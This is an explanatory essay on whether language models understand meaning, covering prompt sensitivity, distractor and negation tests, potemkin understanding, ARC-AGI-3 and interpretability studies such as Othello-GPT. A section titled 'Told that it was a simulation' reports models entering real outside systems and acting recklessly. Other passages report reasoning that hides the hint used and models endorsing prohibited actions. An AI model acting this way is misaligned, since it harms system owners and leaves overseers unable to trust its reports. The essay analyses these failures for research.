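The words the models had to answer with made a bigger difference. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median score was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant the second text followed and "no" meant it didn't than when the two were swapped. Testers hope to find this kind of sensitivity, but the models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the two pairs mean nearly the same thing here.

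Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. A language model wrote candidates about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The most successful candidates became the starting point for the next round. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested, averaged 73% on seven sets of questions with the winning prompts, compared with 60% with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and 68% with prompts that a program had tailored to each task. Three smaller models did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with the best alternative.

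This doesn't establish that the models are blind to meaning, because an irrelevant remark in front of a sum leaves the sum intact, and the models could still read it. Batorski and colleagues checked the winning prompts on new questions, so the improvement wasn't just luck. It shows that a prompt can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

More worryingly, they also found that irrelevant prompts were usually better at getting a model to give even numbers than the direct order "Always pick an even number". Irrelevant prompts could also make a model favour the first of several options, though meaning may have played a part there, because those prompts focused on themes of being first.

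A cleaner test changes only the rule. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), small models get the same passage and question twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an instruction to answer incorrectly. A model that can identify the right option has the information it needs to avoid it, so if it gives the right answer both times, it is failing to follow the instruction. The paper therefore recommends scoring task competence and instruction following separately. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) extends the idea to eight kinds of instruction that go against a model's training habits, such as writing code without comments or making deliberate typing errors. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a notice saying that "Stop" means "go" until noon.

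### Kiwis that don't count

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made versions with an added fact that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

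| Percentage correct | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The irrelevant fact lowered scores far more than the new numbers did. The extra length can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o still scored 88.0% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that did affect the answer. The researchers suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

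Mentioning that some kiwis are small doesn't change the task-relevant meaning of the question, so a model that subtracts them fails at meaning-invariance. This looks like the letter-matcher's mistake, with the word "smaller" in place of the letters S, T, O, P. But some schoolchildren would probably subtract the small kiwis too, because arithmetic problems rarely include useless facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show how much models and children differ.

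The smaller drops in the middle column of the table are weaker evidence. There were only 100 original questions, so a model that gets 96% of such questions right will often score two points higher or lower by chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models, accounting for the fact that the 50 versions of a question are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and for five of those the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. The new questions also contained somewhat larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a different test that other researchers prefer, though they don't think such testing adds much.

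Długosz and colleagues did not cover the effect of irrelevant facts, where the drops in performance are much too large to be chance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes an experiment that added distracting material to the same 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed, but newer models from 2025, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. The performance of the strongest models of late 2026 would probably drop even less. If so, the 2024 result reflects weaknesses in particular models rather than a limit on what language models can do.

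### Paraphrase and negation

The stronger models in that experiment also handled paraphrases and changes of format well. But as the cardboard box shows, consistent answers are not enough. A tester also needs to check that the answer changes when the meaning does, and negation is a natural way to do this because one short word can reverse the right answer.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares pairs of prompts in which adding a negation should make the model switch from one answer to the other. Most models were nearly perfect on the positive prompts, but all of them did significantly worse on the negated ones. A second measure showed that the models reacted to the negation internally, but not in a way that corrected the final answer, so their errors looked like the letter-matcher braking for "Do not stop".

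Suppose a model scores two possible answers 10 and 6 and always picks the one with the higher score. Adding "not" to the prompt makes the first answer wrong but lowers its score only to 7, so the model still picks it. The word had a large effect on the score, but a tester who records only the answer can't distinguish this model from one that ignores "not".

The form of a negation also affects models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or the word "not", as in "unlikely" and "not likely". The paper also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one.

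Good pairs of original and negated questions are hard to write, because adding "not" to a question doesn't always reverse its answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that uses rules to negate questions from existing benchmarks, then has programs, language models and people check the results.

Some apparent failures to understand meaning may come from losing track of a sentence's structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, describing either plausible or implausible events. On the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences, Claude got 18.0% right when the events were plausible and 15.6% when they weren't. Those scores rose to 58.8% and 60.8% when it could reason before answering. Plausibility made little difference in either case, so Claude wasn't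 simply guessing what usually happens. Most people also lose track of such sentences after a couple of levels.

A model can also give a right answer with a wrong explanation. In an experiment in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged 256 logic problems in each of several formats and had to support its judgments with diagrams. When the problems used ordinary words, it judged 255 correctly, but its explanation was wrong for 16 of those. It judged all 256 correctly only when long strings of random symbols replaced the words, and even then about one in ten of its explanations was wrong. Belief bias can't explain the mistakes in that format, because the symbols had no meaning. A tester who checked only the judgments would have missed nearly all of the errors in these two formats.

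### Potemkin understanding

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams for people depend on such connections between abilities. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal whether someone understands it. A language model may misunderstand the concept in some other way, and then it can pass the exam without understanding it.

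Let f(x) be 1 if a person or model counts x as a correct use of the concept and 0 otherwise, and let f* give the correct verdicts. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, S, such that any person who gets all of S right must have f = f*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if f(x) = f*(x) for everything in S, but f ≠ f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. A letter-matcher that could recite the definition of an order to stop, but still braked for "Do not stop", would fit the description.

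Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. The overall potemkin rate was 55% for classifying examples and 40% each for producing and editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme.

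The 55% is double the models' actual error rate in classification, which was about 28%. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post then halves all three rates, but only the classification rate had been doubled. The models did fail about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

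The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of right and wrong answers, but they didn't measure how people score on the same tasks, and people who understand "if" still turn over the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle. Some of the items may also be debatable, such as the psychology questions, for which experts looked for biases in 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting.

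Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one correct definition is too little evidence that a model understands a concept. When they also required the model to classify several examples correctly before counting it as understanding the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. So the gap between defining a concept and applying it isn't just a result of choosing an easy first question.

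They also had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judge in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time. For o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, the figure was under 2%. Most of the models come from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't infer much about current models from these rates. But in the models tested, a good definition of a concept was weak evidence that the model could use the concept flexibly, whether or not people make similar mistakes.

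### Games without instructions

Definitions and paraphrases are common in training text, so an AI system may be able to reproduce them from memory. The ARC-AGI tests were designed to reduce how much memory helps. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. It shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every task is different, so nobody can succeed by recalling old answers. Most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

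ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead. Nobody tells the player what the moves do, what the rules are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. A player who needs fewer actions scores higher. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out a goal among the abilities the games require. The shapes on the screen are a little like Brandom's coloured stickers before the owner of the attic explained them.

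When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test. The low scores in March were therefore not proof that language models can't discover unstated rules.

*DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that copy the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps to beat a level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people. Five games aren't many, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty behind the low ARC-AGI-3 scores lay in reading the grids rather than working out the rules.

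GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores may differ because the adapted setup only presents the game in a form the model can handle more easily, as glasses help a short-sighted player, or because it does some of the model's work. Either way, the score with the adapted setup measures the model and the setup together, just as Hans's best scores depended on both the horse and the questioner.

### Told that it was a simulation

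In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which its models entered real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The models may have failed to grasp what the evidence meant, or they may have grasped it and given it too little weight. Suppose a manager announces a fire drill for noon. At noon, an employee smells smoke, assumes it is part of the drill and finishes an email. This person knows what smoke usually means but trusts the announcement too much. Someone who had never learned to connect smoke with fire would also stay at the desk, but for a different reason.

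A tester could separate these explanations by giving a model the same evidence without telling it that it is in a simulation. If it then concludes that the system is real, it can interpret the evidence. The tester could then restore the statement about the simulation and gradually strengthen the evidence. A model that eventually stops was presumably giving the evidence some weight. If no amount of evidence makes a difference, the model may be responding to the word "simulation" mechanically, as with the letters S, T, O, P.

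Even this wouldn't be conclusive. Someone who knows that Noah built the Ark can still miss the mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it, and a model that interprets evidence correctly when asked to may not do so in the middle of a task.

A model may also identify a problem without acting on it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether models object when a request for recommendations rests on a faulty premise. In about 27% of the cases in which a model's written reasoning identified the fault, its final answer didn't mention it. A tester who read only those answers would have concluded that the model had missed the fault.

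Poor weighing of the evidence seems the likelier explanation of the incidents that Anthropic described. It is hard to discount evidence without registering it in some way, and when testers say that a test is a simulation, that is normally true. But saying that the models "discounted" the evidence is already an interpretation, because they would have acted in much the same way if they had missed its point altogether.

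### What right answers leave open

A model may have seen a test's questions, or close copies of them, during training, which researchers call *contamination*. A memorized answer works like an entry in Block's lookup table, and changing the numbers in a question will expose it. A memorized method is harder to detect, and it isn't obvious that using one should count against the model, since children also learn methods from worked examples.

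The ARC tasks are unique, so a model cannot reuse old answers, but developers can still train it on many similar games. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% might therefore reflect a better general ability to discover rules, more experience with this kind of game, or both. Testers would need very different games to distinguish between these explanations.

A model can also get the right answer from a cue that the tester didn't intend, as Hans did from his questioner's head movements. To study this, researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint had influenced. An earlier study found acknowledgments in only 39% of cases, though its hints were less explicit and its standard for an acknowledgment was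 stricter. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

Better pairs of questions can rule out particular shortcuts. Suppose somebody changes the letter-matcher so that it brakes for "stop" unless the note also contains "not". It would now pass a simple negation test such as "Do not stop", but it would get "Do not fail to stop" wrong until somebody added a rule for "fail". As with the dog that barked at crumpled shirts, there is always a more complicated shortcut left to rule out. Pfungst didn't have to rule out every possible cue, because once he had learned from the blinders where to look, he could see the questioners' heads move.

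## Looking inside language models for states that track meaning

Pfungst could watch the questioners' heads, but he couldn't look inside the horse. Researchers can record every activation in a language model as it reads a note, and they can change any of them partway through. So they can search for a state like the reading robot's H, which comes on for both "Stop" and "Arrêtez-vous", and test whether it affects the model's behavior.

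### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small program that reads a property off a model's activations. To make one, a researcher gives the model thousands of notes, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with the right answer, such as whether the note was an order to stop. The probe learns to predict these labels, and the researcher then tests it on new notes. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results along with a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero:

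total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If the probe succeeds, the information is somewhere in the activations, but the model may never use it. Suppose the toy robot with two internal states, L for the letters of "stop" and O for an order to stop, has a braking score of 1 × L + 0 × O. A probe that computes O − 0.5 will identify every order to stop. For "Arrêtez-vous", L is 0 and O is 1, so the probe's total is 0.5 and it correctly answers yes. But the robot's braking score is 0, so it doesn't stop.

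The researcher exposes the problem with a *causal intervention*, showing the robot the same note but switching O from 1 to 0. The robot behaves exactly as before, whereas switching L from 0 to 1 makes it brake. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a property may be easy to decode from the activations without affecting the output.

A probe can also succeed by computing the meaning itself instead of finding it in the model's internal states. A large enough network could learn to identify orders from photographs of the notes, but that wouldn't show that the paper understood them. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

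### A board the model never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a small language model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move using only lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, from 20 million computer-generated games. They did not give it the rules or any images of the board.

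On new games, Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That version chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been repeating memorized games.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. More complex, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

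Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially strong evidence that the model used the board state encoded in its activations, because these positions couldn't have appeared in its training games.

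The nonlinear probes left some doubt because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, the probe, rather than the model, might have been computing the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on a different question, whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes were right up to 99.6% of the time.

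The wording of the question matters so much because a linear probe can add two numbers but can't multiply them. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when s × t = +1, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from s and t, even if it can read both.

High accuracy can still be misleading, because many discs never change colour and are easy to get right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with predictions that ignored the colour changes. The probe closed 92% of the gap between those predictions and a perfect score, so the model must have tracked most of the changes.

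Other models and games give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they represented the board in very similar ways. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model trained on Sudoku. Parts of its network each concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes, where they lower the scores of digits already present and raise the scores of missing digits.

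### The opposite of "hot"

A full language model deals with far more than 64 squares, and researchers can't guess in advance everything it might represent. They often train a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to become active for one recognizable thing, such as a place or a kind of word. The second network must rebuild the original activations from only a few features at a time, which encourages it to find patterns that the model actually combines.

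Suppose a model has to complete "The opposite of 'hot' is" in English and the equivalent sentence in French. It would normally answer "cold" and "froid". A researcher now removes its state for "hot" and puts in the state it has when it reads "small" in an English sentence. The result should depend on what that state does:

| What the "small" state does | English answer | French answer |
|---|---|---|
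| Represents smallness, whatever the language | "large" | "grand" |
| Represents only the English word | "large" | "froid", or nonsense |
| Makes the model more likely to say "small" | "small" | "small" or "petit" |
| Nothing, because the model doesn't use it | "cold" | "froid" |

The last row assumes that some other state also carries the information about "hot", since otherwise removing it would affect the answer.

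Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made the reverse swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English request. In each language, the model gave a suitable opposite of "hot", as one would expect from the first row of the table.

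They also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the request. When they replaced the features for that language, the model gave the same answer in a different language. A system that only matched letters couldn't do this, because "small", "petit" and "小" have no letters in common.

The features did not overlap completely, though. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. English also seemed to be the model's default output language. For the switch to synonyms, the researchers had to make the new features six times as strong as normal. Such a large change could put a model into a state that never arises in ordinary use, although it would be surprising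 if the model then produced a correct French synonym by chance.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The experiments therefore show that the model has some shared states, but not how often it uses them.

Later studies have looked at more languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined grammar in fifteen languages and four models and found that the models reused mechanisms across languages. These mechanisms transferred best around "hubs", languages that resemble many of the others. A feature that recurs across languages may not have an effect in each of them, so *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether features that seem to start a translation in Google's Gemma models still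 do so when the languages change.

### A shared space for languages, sums and code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models share representations across other kinds of input as well as human languages. They borrow the idea of a hub from neuroscience, where some researchers think that one region of the brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and the other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a space in the middle layers where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whether they are English or Chinese sentences, sums, code or pictures.

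They first compared the activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. A sentence and its translation had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. But a sentence and its translation share a topic, so this could happen even if the activations encoded only roughly what each sentence was about.

A stricter test paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal record of who sold what to whom. Wu and colleagues made a wrong version of each record by swapping the two names, so that Evelyn became the seller. Both versions contained the same words, so a system that registered only which words were present couldn't have told them apart. The sentence's activations were generally closer to those for the right record, which is good evidence of sensitivity to meaning, although BLOOM, an older model, did little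 better than chance.

Another technique, the *logit lens*, treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and checks which word they would produce. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its middle layers favoured the English version of the next word, and the Chinese version took over only in the layers near the end. Baichuan-2, which had learned mostly from Chinese text, showed the reverse pattern for English. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a theory that models convert the input into shared concepts, process those concepts, and then convert the result into the output language.

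Wu and colleagues also changed Llama-3's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts, adding the difference between its states for the English words "Good" and "Bad". This made the continuations more positive or more negative about as effectively as using the Spanish or Chinese words.

Their arithmetic experiment is more ambiguous. Llama-2 and Llama-3 completed sums such as "4=1+3". Just before the model wrote the 3, Wu and colleagues added the difference between its states for the English words "two" and "three". At the best settings, more than 90% of 846 sums changed as they had predicted. In this example, the model wrote 2 and then corrected the total with "+1", giving "4=1+2+1". They took the correction to show that the change had affected the model's reasoning. But a model with no altered state might also have added "+1" after a 2, simply because the sum was unfinished.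 The change from 3 to 2 is clearer evidence that the states for the English words affected the sum.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicates that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the estimate and the last digit to get 95.

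When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. It had produced the 95 with the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

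The model uses the route through the last digits even when nobody has asked it to add anything, though this route could be called just a small lookup table, since only 100 pairs of digits are possible. In a list of references, for example, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18.

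The journal example is better evidence of flexible competence than the sum. The model had to treat the year as determined by the volume number and the founding date, and then reuse a state that it also used for ordinary sums. A table like Block's, with a separate entry for every conversation, would not need such a state.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings like these to argue that asking whether a model understands involves several questions. They think understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a mechanism connects.

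*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The main example is a feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For the robot, conceptual understanding would mean having one state for orders to stop, whatever their wording.

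*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also involve tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board. A robot would need this to remember that an order to stop was still in force, and to cancel it when somebody said "Carry on".

*Principled understanding*, the highest tier, connects many facts through a rule. In the best example, a 2023 experiment, Nanda and others trained a small network to add numbers "modulo 113", which is like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to zero at 113. For instance, 55 + 71 makes 126, which becomes 13 after subtracting 113. The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

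The network had learned to represent numbers as positions on circles. To add a and b, it combined the two rotations and then scored every possible answer c, roughly as follows:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is a circle's turning speed as a multiple of the slowest circle's, and the sum runs over several circles. A cosine has its maximum value, 1, when its angle is zero, so the correct answer scores 1 on every circle.

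One circle wouldn't separate the answers well enough. On the slowest circle, where k = 1, the correct answer of 13 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. On a circle where k = 20, 14 scores only 0.44, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.998. Because 30 scores only 0.59 on the slowest circle, adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 13, 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. The real network used five speeds, and it could solve sums that weren't in its training examples because the same calculation works for all sums.

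This convincingly shows that training can produce a rule instead of a list of answers. It is less clear that such a rule belongs at the top of a scale of understanding. A pocket calculator also follows a general rule for addition, and few people think it understands more than a model that can recognize a bridge in pictures and in several languages. The tiers seem more useful for describing what a mechanism can do than for ranking whole systems. A reading robot would need all three working together.

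### One model or many shortcuts

The experiments so far mostly identify mechanisms that work well. Critics suspect that a model relies mainly on many local shortcuts, and that researchers have picked out the few parts that resemble a coherent picture of the world.

Othello-GPT gives them some support. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to choose legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed its moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. It had apparently learned simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Other researchers have found rules that apply only after particular moves, and neurons that track how far the game has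 gone.

The model's internal representation of the board still affected its predictions late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues altered that representation in late positions, the model made 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 if the alteration had had no effect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that in cases like this one, a world model explains only part of what a network does. That seems right, but it counts only against the claim that the board representation explains everything the network does.

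A 2024 study gave the critics stronger evidence. Keyon Vafa and others trained models to predict a taxi's turns through Manhattan, and the best one chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the streets were badly tangled, and the model made many more mistakes when the taxi was forced to take detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

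In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same model and found a good map after all. Probes could identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its internal record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the model's next predicted turn would lead from there to the destination. The turn was correct in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. In a harder test, they put in the state for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's state grew most. The correct intersection's state did so for 76.6% of the streets.

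They attribute the mistakes to the model storing thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long rides unlike those in training, the signal for the taxi's current position gets weaker, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made such turns much less likely.

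The spaghetti map was therefore poor evidence about the map inside the model, because a model with an excellent map can still lose track of its position and make a wrong turn. Those errors still matter, since an accurate map is of little use to a model that can't keep track of where it is.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, revise their earlier proposal to deal with this. They compare a language model to a jury whose members work in shifts and leave notes for one another. Some members reason well and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to deliver one verdict. Finding one good reasoner doesn't show how the jury reached that verdict. Queloz and Beckmann therefore require sound mechanisms that the model uses reliably, in the right situations, and that control what it finally does.

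Their 2025 paper describes a case where the last condition fails. In language models, it identifies a mechanism that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to believable content can override it. A model may then reject a valid argument even though part of the model processed it correctly. This may explain belief bias in models.

### Labels that researchers supply

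Features in a network are unlabeled, so researchers choose names for them, such as "small" or "order to stop". They look at examples that activate a feature and decide what the examples have in common, and they may see what they expect to see. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs because people describe Othello that way, and Nanda and colleagues call this a warning against "projecting our preconceptions".

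Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which one technique for finding features produced seemingly interpretable features from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. So a sensible-looking list of examples for a feature is weak evidence that its label is correct.

Interventions are a better check, as long as researchers choose the labels first. Lindsey and colleagues did this, and used their labels to predict that swapping two features in a French sentence would make the model answer with a particular kind of French word. A wrong label would probably have led to a different prediction. Beckmann and colleagues also made changes of the same size in random directions, to check that the effects didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

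A label can pass such tests and still be too narrow or too broad. A feature for famous landmarks would also activate for the Golden Gate Bridge, so Anthropic's researchers checked that their feature activated most strongly only for that bridge. In the robot's case, H could mean "order to stop" or "situation in which braking scores well", and the results of an experiment that used only notes would fit both labels. Showing the robot a wet floor, where braking scores well without an order to stop, could distinguish them.

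### What the states are about

A state that tracks a property may not have original meaning, even if it has been labeled correctly. Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello-GPT study, compares the model to a crow that listens through a window while two people play Othello and call out their moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves itself. Somebody then finds two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out in the pattern of the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out moves that fit the new arrangement.

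The crow's seeds track a particular board in a particular room. The standard version of Othello-GPT learned from computer-generated games, so its states had no physical board to track. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that a convention connects each token, such as A4, with a square. People adopted that convention and could use the same tokens for another activity with the same structure. But two people who play Othello by calling out moves without a board are still thinking about positions in the game. The lack of a physical board therefore doesn't settle whether Othello-GPT's states are about Othello.

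A language model's feature for heat has a closer connection to heat itself, because many of the people who wrote the training text had felt it. Whether that connection is enough for the feature to mean heat depends on the theory of content. Intervening on the feature can't show which theory is right, because it changes how strongly the feature is active but not the history and surroundings that, according to many of those theories, determine what the feature means.

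Interventions don't answer the exclusion argument either, because the researcher is always changing numbers stored in a physical machine. But they do show which of those numbers affect the output, and whether the model uses them the same way for "small" and "petit".

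## Whether the line is sharp

The warehouse staff understand the note on the box's lid, but the box doesn't. People who agree on this still disagree about what separates the two and where a language model belongs. Some think the difference is one of kind and group today's AI with the box, while others think it is only one of degree. A third view is that "understanding" covers several abilities, so a system can have some without the others. A fourth is that a system understands if treating it as something that understands is the best way to predict it.

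### A difference in kind

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that a system understands only if the meanings of its states help to explain what it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion. By this criterion, a program that produces sensible-looking sentences understands only if it produces them because of what the words mean, rather than because of which words tend to occur near which others. Titus thinks the second explanation is better for language models. People choose words for their meaning, so the positions of words in text reflect meaning, and a program can use those positions without being sensitive to the meaning behind them.

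Titus allows that formal properties alone may drive a system, provided that its states change in ways that respect their meanings. She does not object that every step in a model is arithmetic, an objection that would apply equally to neurons.

Titus's case relies heavily on the fact that developers train the models to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring that predicting text is all the models do. They call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a complete account of how it works. Titus thought that studying the causes inside a network was a promising way to test her criterion, but she found the evidence available in 2023 weak.

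An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku now provides stronger evidence. When researchers replaced the model's features for smallness with features for heat, it gave an opposite of "hot" in three languages. Word statistics may explain how the model acquired those features, but the researchers predicted the effect of the swap from what the features meant. So at least some states of language models seem to meet Titus's criterion, though the experiment doesn't show how many do.

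Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye use intentions to draw the line. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is still false because she meant the animal. They conclude that intentions help to determine what words mean, and that a language model's words mean nothing because the model has no suitable intentions.

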